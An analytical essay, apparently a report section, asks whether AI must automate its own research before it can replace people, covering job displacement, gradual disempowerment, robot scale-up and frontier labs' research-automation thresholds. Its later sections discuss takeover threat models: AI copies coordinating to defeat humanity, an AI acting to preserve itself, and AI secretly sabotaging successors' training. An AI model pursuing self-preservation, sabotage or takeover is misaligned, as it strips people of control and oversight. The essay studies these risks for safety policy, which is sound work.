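Money can also accelerate AI progress. In one loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better AI produces more output, which pays for more chips, which train better AI. This loop doesn't involve better algorithms, so it could work even if AI never did any research. It could continue with people making every decision about the next model, as long as each model earned enough to pay for a much larger one. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

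That growth isn't yet self-sustaining. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that this loop would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the capabilities index brought in about 15% more money for chips. They also cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the index rises by about 15 points a year, revenue grows by only about 7% per point, even if all of that growth comes from better models. Investors have paid for much of the difference, but they could stop doing so.

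The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This shows how little automation elsewhere might be needed for self-improving software to cause explosive economic growth. Because the simulation assumes that AI can do software research without people, it can't show that growth would explode without that ability.

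## Whether AI could replace people without building its own successors

"Replace" can mean taking over people's jobs, taking over the decisions that steer the economy and the state, or carrying on with no people at all. AI may need the ability to build AI on its own for some of these and not for others. If machines did every job except research, for example, most people would have lost their jobs even though no AI had designed another. They might still own the machines, elect governments and pass laws, in which case AI would not have replaced them as decision-makers.

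### Jobs

An employer deciding whether to give a task to AI cares mostly about what the AI costs and how often it fails. Suppose a person does the task for *w* dollars. An AI attempts it for *c*, somebody checks the result for *k*, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost is *c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which is less than *w* whenever

*p* > (*c* + *k*)/*w*

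If the person costs $50, the AI $2 and the check $10, AI saves money once it succeeds more than 24% of the time. If the check costs $40, it has to succeed more than 84% of the time. Mistakes that the checker misses add a further cost, which may be trivial for a product description and enormous for a drug dose. Who designed the AI doesn't affect this calculation. A translator loses the same work whether 2,000 engineers or another model built the AI. Human researchers have been making AI cheaper and more reliable for years, though automated research might speed this up.

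In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a similar calculation for robots. A $30,000 robot that works 24 hours a day in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This leaves out repairs, which may be the largest cost.

A job also contains many tasks, and AI may do some long before the rest. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher forecasts when AI will produce usable work on particular tasks, such as rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The researcher expects AI to manage such tasks within a few years, but adds that this doesn't mean losing the job by early 2029.

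AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly payroll records covering millions of Americans. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each age group. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, with no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. They also allowed for changes at each firm, so a bad year for particular companies can't easily explain the gap. But some of the fall may be a correction after technology firms hired many junior programmers during the pandemic.

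The Budget Lab at Yale, by contrast, reported no discernible disruption in October 2025, using government survey data. It compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed after earlier technologies such as the internet. It also compared the jobs of graduates aged 20 to 24 with those of graduates aged 25 to 34. Any recent divergence was small, and a weak job market could explain it as well as AI could. Both studies are now more than a year old. Their findings are compatible, because a collapse in hiring of junior programmers would barely alter the national mix of occupations.

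Slow adoption may be another reason the national figures have moved so little. In Census Bureau surveys, only a minority of American firms report using AI.

If AI did cause the gap among young workers, it did so while people still directed AI development. In that case, AI can replace people in at least some jobs without first being able to build AI on its own, though it is unclear how many.

### Whether most jobs have to wait for automated research

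In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of a researcher's tasks depend on abilities other than pure reasoning, such as acting independently, working with images and screens as well as text, and keeping a long project coherent. An AI with all those abilities, they say, could also do most other jobs. If so, AI will be able to replace most workers at least as early as it can do research alone, and it won't need automated research first to take more than a few jobs.

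They also think AI that did ordinary work across the economy would add more value than AI that did only research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to them, reports that they base this on an estimate that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity.

The estimate comes from a world where the number of researchers grew slowly, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a company suddenly had millions of them. The argument about order is also weaker for AI research than for research in general, because an AI researcher mostly writes code and reads results on a screen, whereas a biologist has to handle cells. AI companies also work hardest at automating their own jobs. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential at tasks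 unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers are busy elsewhere. Teachers and novelists would then experience automation more abruptly than researchers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects a similar order. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to an industry's output if its people vanished. In farming, output would so far always have fallen to zero, because tractors don't drive themselves to the fields. At the stage she calls "adequacy", machines could just keep some output going without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", people only hinder the work. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a year of that. She expects the resulting AIs to then learn most other skills from very little data.

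AI's early success at coding favours Cotra's order, in which AI research is automated before other jobs, over Erdil and Barnett's. But even if Cotra is right, automating AI research need not be what makes it possible to automate the other jobs. Human researchers can train AI to do accounting or legal work directly, and already do.

### Decisions

People could keep their incomes and still lose control of where their society is going. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen with no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no AI plotting to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

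1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
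5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even enough to feed themselves.

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. A worker can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want money, and has money to spend because someone pays for their work. If AI does the work instead, people stop earning wages, and businesses have less reason to sell to them.

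States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states responsive to their citizens. A government that taxes AI companies and defends itself with drones has less reason to listen to them. Binder points out that some governments already fund themselves with oil revenue and often ignore their people, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

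This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Minimum wage laws and payroll taxes apply to people but not to AI, so they raise *w* in the formula without changing *c*. Students may stop training for work they expect AI to do, which would leave fewer people able to take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose they now receive nearly all of an economy's output, and their income grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After 20 years they are 80% richer but receive only about 1% of the output. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks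 prosperous.

None of the six steps depends on who designs the AI. The AI has to be good enough and cheap enough to do nearly everything people do for companies and governments, which is a very high standard, but the process would work the same way if human researchers designed every new model. Automated research might speed up the process, giving people less time to notice and respond.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let AI replace them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback in scenarios where AI does replace people only makes matters worse. In these scenarios, workers don't organise, voters don't revolt and governments don't reverse course. He borrows a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

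He is right that a smooth transition is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but they argue that it weakens as the process goes on. A strike has little force when AI can do the strikers' work, and a state that limits AI's role in its economy may fall behind one that doesn't. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people resist early. Jedlička thinks they might, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Similarly, the belief that superhuman AI is coming could cause upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

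Oil states also offer some evidence against the argument. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one although the state could live on oil revenue for a long time. Institutions can outlast the dependence that produced them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police its streets and drill for the oil, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs people at all.

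People can delegate decisions to AI without losing control of them. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. They suggest asking whether an organisation could really take a decision back from AI. A hospital network might have the legal right to switch off its scheduling system, and physical access to the servers, but the right would be of little use if nobody on staff remembered how to schedule 4,000 operations a week. Keeping trained staff and a tested backup would keep the right usable, but competition discourages the expense.

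AI might also leave a few people making the decisions for everyone else. If ten executives controlled the machines that did all the work, humans would still make the decisions, but for most people the result might be much the same as if AI made them. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners could lose control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

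### What AI would need to continue without people

Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems, together with chips, factories, power stations and robots, that could keep making copies of itself if every person suddenly died. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that robots would have to keep the electricity on and repair the buildings that house the chips. The chips would eventually fail, so robots would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto them with lithography machines, which are some of the most complicated machines ever made. Other robots would have to make the lithography machines, and the robots themselves would need replacing. If one essential job in this chain still required a person, and the AIs could not work around it, they would eventually stop running.

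The claim that AI must first be able to build AI on its own is strongest when applied to replacing humans, because no people would be left to help. But AI could keep replacing its hardware without changing the model that runs on it. A population of AIs could in principle run copies of one model for centuries as long as it kept making chips, and so be self-sufficient without ever building a better AI. Conversely, an AI might be able to design its successors alone but still depend on technicians in Taiwan to make its chips and on power companies to run them.

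The ability to replace people and the ability to build new AI would probably arrive together. Cotra thinks a growing AI population would have to discover new science and technology as it used up materials, polluted its surroundings or ran into hazards such as solar storms. A fixed model could do some of this by keeping notes and running experiments, as human scientists do without new brains. But an AI that could repair a lithography machine and find substitutes for scarce metals could very likely train a new model as well. AIs that could survive after every person died would almost certainly be able to build new AI, whether or not they did.

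It is less clear that AI must be able to build its own successors before it can replace people. In Cotra's forecast it must, because automated research produces the AIs that learn to run mines and factories. Binder assumes no recursive self-improvement and no new technology beyond AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Human researchers could build that AI, and it could then automate physical production without improving itself.

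### How fast machines could build the machines

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly an automated economy could grow. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow. For example, suppose an economy has two industries, electricity and robots, that use up their inputs each year. Making a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of electricity and 0.3 robots, and making a robot takes 0.3 units of electricity and 0.2 robots. Making one of each therefore takes half a unit of electricity and half a robot. If the economy starts with one of each and puts everything into production, it can make two of each, so it doubles every year.

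Using the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, Binder finds that an automated version of that economy could also double roughly every year. With construction time included, it would still double in well under two years. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they are a small part of total output. If the economy used half its output for people instead of growth, it would double every 20 months. He expects oil to run short, but replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would only lengthen the doubling time to about two years. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview in which Binder discusses this "industrial explosion", says roughly annual doubling holds even with heavy regulation.

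Today's economy wouldn't start at that speed, because it makes very few robots. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. A few tasks that only people can do wouldn't stop this at first. If people have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. But if there were no people left to do that task, even a gap of one task in 20 might stop AI from continuing.

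The tables show how much steel or electricity an industry buys, but not whether a machine could do the industry's work. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, raises this problem in a debate with Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of technicians know which settings stop a particular machine from failing, and much of that knowledge isn't written down.

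Cotra answers that companies will have good reason to train AI on such work, because chip factories already struggle to meet demand. AI may also get much better at figuring out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. This argument seems plausible for chip factories but less convincing for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where automating a small workshop may never be worth the effort. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those cases.

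Lee and Cotra also disagree about robots. Lee thinks today's humanoids lack good hands and break down too often. He compares them with Starship's delivery robots, simple wheeled boxes that drive at four miles an hour. Those robots seemed about to spread everywhere when he first wrote about them, but six years later they were still rare. Cotra suspects humanoids mainly lack good brains, in which case better AI could make existing bodies useful.

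Even good robots would take time to produce in large numbers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that robot output has doubled about every three years on average across all types. A shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and exactly, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times present output, which is therefore roughly 17,000 a year. Lee thinks replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots. Reaching an output of 100 million a year would take about 12.5 doublings, which is 38 years at the average pace and 12.5 years if output doubles annually.

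| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | | Less than 10% |
| Median date | Within 10 years | About 50 years away |
| Never | | 10% to 20% |

Cotra's forecast requires either growth faster than a doubling every year or far fewer robots than Lee expects. She also considers a route in which very intelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, so that a billion humanoids are never needed. That route seems to require AI well beyond today's, so it depends more on automated research. The robot route requires less new science, but the problems Lee raises with repairs and suppliers seem hard to solve within ten years.

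### Harm before self-sufficiency

AI could replace people as decision-makers while still needing them for physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions for manual work. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough to keep such a system going. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread across the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers in Chile.

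Cotra argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. This gives people some protection against an AI that acts to preserve itself and takes into account what it depends on, but not against a terrorist using AI or an AI that causes a disaster by mistake.

Sienicki and Sienicki examine such cases in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that dangerous AI needn't be superintelligent or hostile. In a fragile enough system, one action could start failures that spread through power, communications and supply networks even after the AI had been switched off. Those failures could do enormous damage long before any robot could repair a chip factory. If they killed everyone, the AIs would soon fail too, and nothing would have replaced humanity.

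They don't claim to have shown that this would happen, and they set a demanding standard for anyone who does. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed every major government could still leave survivors able to rebuild. An argument for extinction has to explain why it wouldn't. They therefore divide the probability of a permanent catastrophe into two parts:

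*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

*C* is a civilisation-wide disaster that involves AI. *E* is human extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, or the permanent loss of human influence. *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three after a disaster. If *C* had a probability of 10% and *Q* were 95%, the disaster route would add half a percentage point to the probability of *E*. The last term covers routes with no disaster, such as gradual disempowerment. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities, but improving *Q* with seed stores or backup communications would help whether or not AI could build AI.

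Building new AI might matter most in a deliberate takeover. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a world in which the strong take whatever they want from the weak. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips starts with no power. To gain power quickly, it would have to switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power, and in this model the danger comes only from that more powerful AI. But the second AI would have a different goal and would take everything the first one had. The paperclip AI would face the same problem of control that people face with AI, so it would leave the second one off.

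The result assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialists with goals of their own, and that the weak can't band together against the strong. Both assumptions might fail for copies of a single model. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could then win if they coordinated. They would need enough chips to run on, but not a more capable successor. Copies with the same goal would also have less to fear from one another than the paperclip AI has from its specialist. But an instruction such as "protect this company's servers" could set two copies against each other if they worked for different companies.

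## Autonomous AI generation as a warning line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities an AI might gain and the precautions the company plans to take when it does. All three frameworks cover the ability to do AI research. A company can draw a line there just because it thinks the danger would grow quickly afterward, without believing that AI must be able to build AI before it can surpass or replace people.

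### The three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

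1. Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. It observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling is measured against progress without much help from AI, including the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

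Anthropic used to have a lower threshold as well. Its March 2025 policy separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the July version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier ones. A threshold that nobody can apply objectively is a poor test, but this one would have given more warning, and Anthropic dropped it just as its models were getting close to it.

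The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would consider this met if the model is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if improvements like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months.

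Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set one threshold at AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another at AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still has thresholds for AI research, and adds a lower level for models that are good at acting unnoticed and understanding their own situation.

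| | Speed of progress | Ability to do researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the normal pace | All its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI, High | | An engineer-level assistant for every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Substantially faster than before | Any team working to improve AI |

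Unlike Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research, none of these thresholds measures AI's share of the work. The thresholds for replacing researchers come closest to autonomous AI generation, although an AI could replace every researcher and still rely on managers to choose between its projects. AI could reach the speed thresholds much earlier. By the formula for partly automated research, if AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would be five times as fast, and people could still make every essential decision.

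The companies also require safeguards at different points. OpenAI won't deploy a model rated High until safeguards reduce the risk enough, and for one rated Critical it requires safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. Once a model reaches a research threshold, Google DeepMind requires safeguards before releasing it or putting it to high-risk use internally, but not before developing it further. The timing matters because a company can use an AI to do research for years without selling it.

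Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and do ambitious research into protecting its models from theft. For the whole industry, it recommends much stricter safeguards that would stop even a malicious chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, because it thinks that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

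### The thresholds in practice

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the acceleration that could come before full automation.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but the public could not have confirmed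 this from its report.

By autumn, Anthropic's models seemed much closer to the threshold. In August, the company said they had not met it. In September, according to thezvi, it estimated in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. At the start of November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate of 1.9 a few days later.

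On 6 November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She argued that Anthropic's policy requires a doubling that AI plausibly caused, and that METR found roughly a doubling and thought AI was responsible for most of it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

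She also argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Anthropic's example shows why. If compute still grows threefold in a year, an 81-fold gain requires methods to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of normal progress in methods. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that

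speed of research ∝ √(labour × compute)

Tripling the speed without extra compute then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the figure at about ten today, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The result depends heavily on her assumption about the relative importance of labour and compute. Tripling the speed would take 27 times as much labour if compute mattered twice as much as labour, but only about five times as much if labour mattered twice as much as compute.

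Anthropic's threshold would have given a much earlier warning if it had been based on researchers' productivity rather than overall progress. Readers had pointed out that an earlier version of the company's policy might refer to doubling productivity, and in April the company clarified that it meant doubling overall progress. In Cotra's model, doubling labour makes methods improve 1.41 times as fast, which in Anthropic's example raises overall progress by only about 21%.

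Anthropic responded within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of its documents. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

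Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Expecting a doubling is enough under the policy, so Anthropic reached the same verdict as Cotra for a different reason. She thought METR's measurements already showed a doubling. Neither claims that AI can now build AI on its own.

Counting expected progress makes sense for a warning because precautions take time to prepare. But outsiders will find the decision hard to check, since it depends on models that don't exist yet. The policy partly addresses this problem. Once a model crosses the threshold, if Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report, it must give an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted copy and ask the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days.

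### Why draw a line at AI research

AI research deserves its own warning line because automating it could make other dangers arrive sooner. An AI that speeds up AI research could soon lead to models that are dangerous in many fields, whereas one that is good at designing weapons is mainly dangerous in that field. Anthropic gives this as one reason for starting with AI research. Google DeepMind is also concerned that automated research could reduce society's ability to manage the risks of AI in general.

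In interviews, 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Their answers don't show how likely an explosion is or whether AI could surpass people without one. But they are enough to justify a warning line, because a danger this serious warrants a warning even if it is unlikely.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that if each model helps produce the next one sooner, people also have less time to check whether the new one is safe before it starts work on its own successor. If thorough testing takes three months, testers can finish when new models arrive every six months, but when they arrive every two, testers have to cut corners, hand the work to AI or delay the next model.

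A company is also in a good position to notice when AI is speeding up its research. A determined criminal might put more effort into hacking with a model than its developer did, and so find abilities that the developer's tests missed. But Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone outside to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is useful evidence of what its models can do.

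### What the line can miss

AI can become dangerous without being able to build AI. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level, because of the model's hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra's possible abilities and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, made stronger safeguards more urgent. It also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research, so the dangers of AI that can hack and AI that can build AI can arise together.

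Besides their AI research thresholds, all three companies' frameworks have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's also have them for hacking. Anthropic's has no hacking threshold, but it has one for AI that could secretly sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors. That threshold requires only a moderate ability to act independently. But gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work, could happen without AI meeting any of the AI research thresholds.

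It may also be unclear when AI crosses a line. After the break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view in the article was that Critical might require a more serious flaw, such as one giving an attacker deep control of an operating system. Experts will find it even harder to agree about something as gradual as the automation of research.

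OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published in November, shows how uneven that automation is. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but at launching them only 35%. These figures don't identify a single day when AI became able to do research. The crossing is just as hard to date by speed, because the threshold of 2 is near the middle of METR's plausible range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3.

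Measuring a speed-up also takes time. If a company needs six months of data to confirm that its progress has doubled, it makes a year's worth of normal progress while it waits. The problem is worse at OpenAI's Critical level, where progress is five times the 2024 pace and three months of waiting for confirmation would bring 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier notice.

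*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* faults that test because OpenAI doesn't define the term and judges for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological risks and hacking, but none for self-improvement. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly says that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

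METR's work at Anthropic is the best attempt so far to solve this problem, though the redactions keep outsiders from checking much of it. thezvi suggests Congress should demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. The companies accept that the public needs more information. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to report signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its compute. Publishing these figures regularly would make gradual change easier to see, but outsiders would still have to verify them.

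### Warning signs and necessary conditions

The practical case for these lines doesn't depend on the claim being true, because a good warning sign doesn't have to be a necessary condition. Fever is a useful sign of flu, even though some people with flu never get one. Exposure to the virus is necessary for flu, but it is a poor warning sign because people rarely notice it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will become dangerously more capable next year. Suppose also that a certain sign would appear beforehand in 70% of the cases where this happens, and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. If the sign appears, the chance of danger rises to

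0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09) ≈ 44%

The sign is far from necessary, since it is absent in three of every ten dangerous cases, but it gives people good reason to act. A condition that is present in every dangerous case and in 90% of the safe ones is much less informative, because finding it raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 11%.

A necessary condition is more useful for reassurance than a warning sign. In this example, the danger cannot occur without the necessary condition, but it still has about a 4% chance of occurring when the warning sign is absent. People who find the claim comforting therefore need AI's ability to build AI to be strictly necessary, but that ability can serve as a warning even if it isn't.

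Even if autonomous AI generation were necessary for AI to surpass or replace humans, it might come too late to be a useful warning. In the *Takeoff Forecast* by Kokotajlo and Lifland, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI matches the best human researchers. A company that waited for full autonomy before improving its security would have to do several years' work in those months. The company might also not notice that it had reached full autonomy, because if engineers kept approving every experiment out of habit, nobody would find out that the AI could work without them.

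A partial speed-up is a better point to begin precautions, even though it isn't necessary for AI to surpass people and may not lead to an explosion. It can serve as a warning while people still make the essential decisions, as it did at Anthropic. Some warnings will be false alarms, and whether those are acceptable depends on the precaution. Keeping better logs is easy enough to begin on weak evidence, but halting a large training run would need a stronger case.
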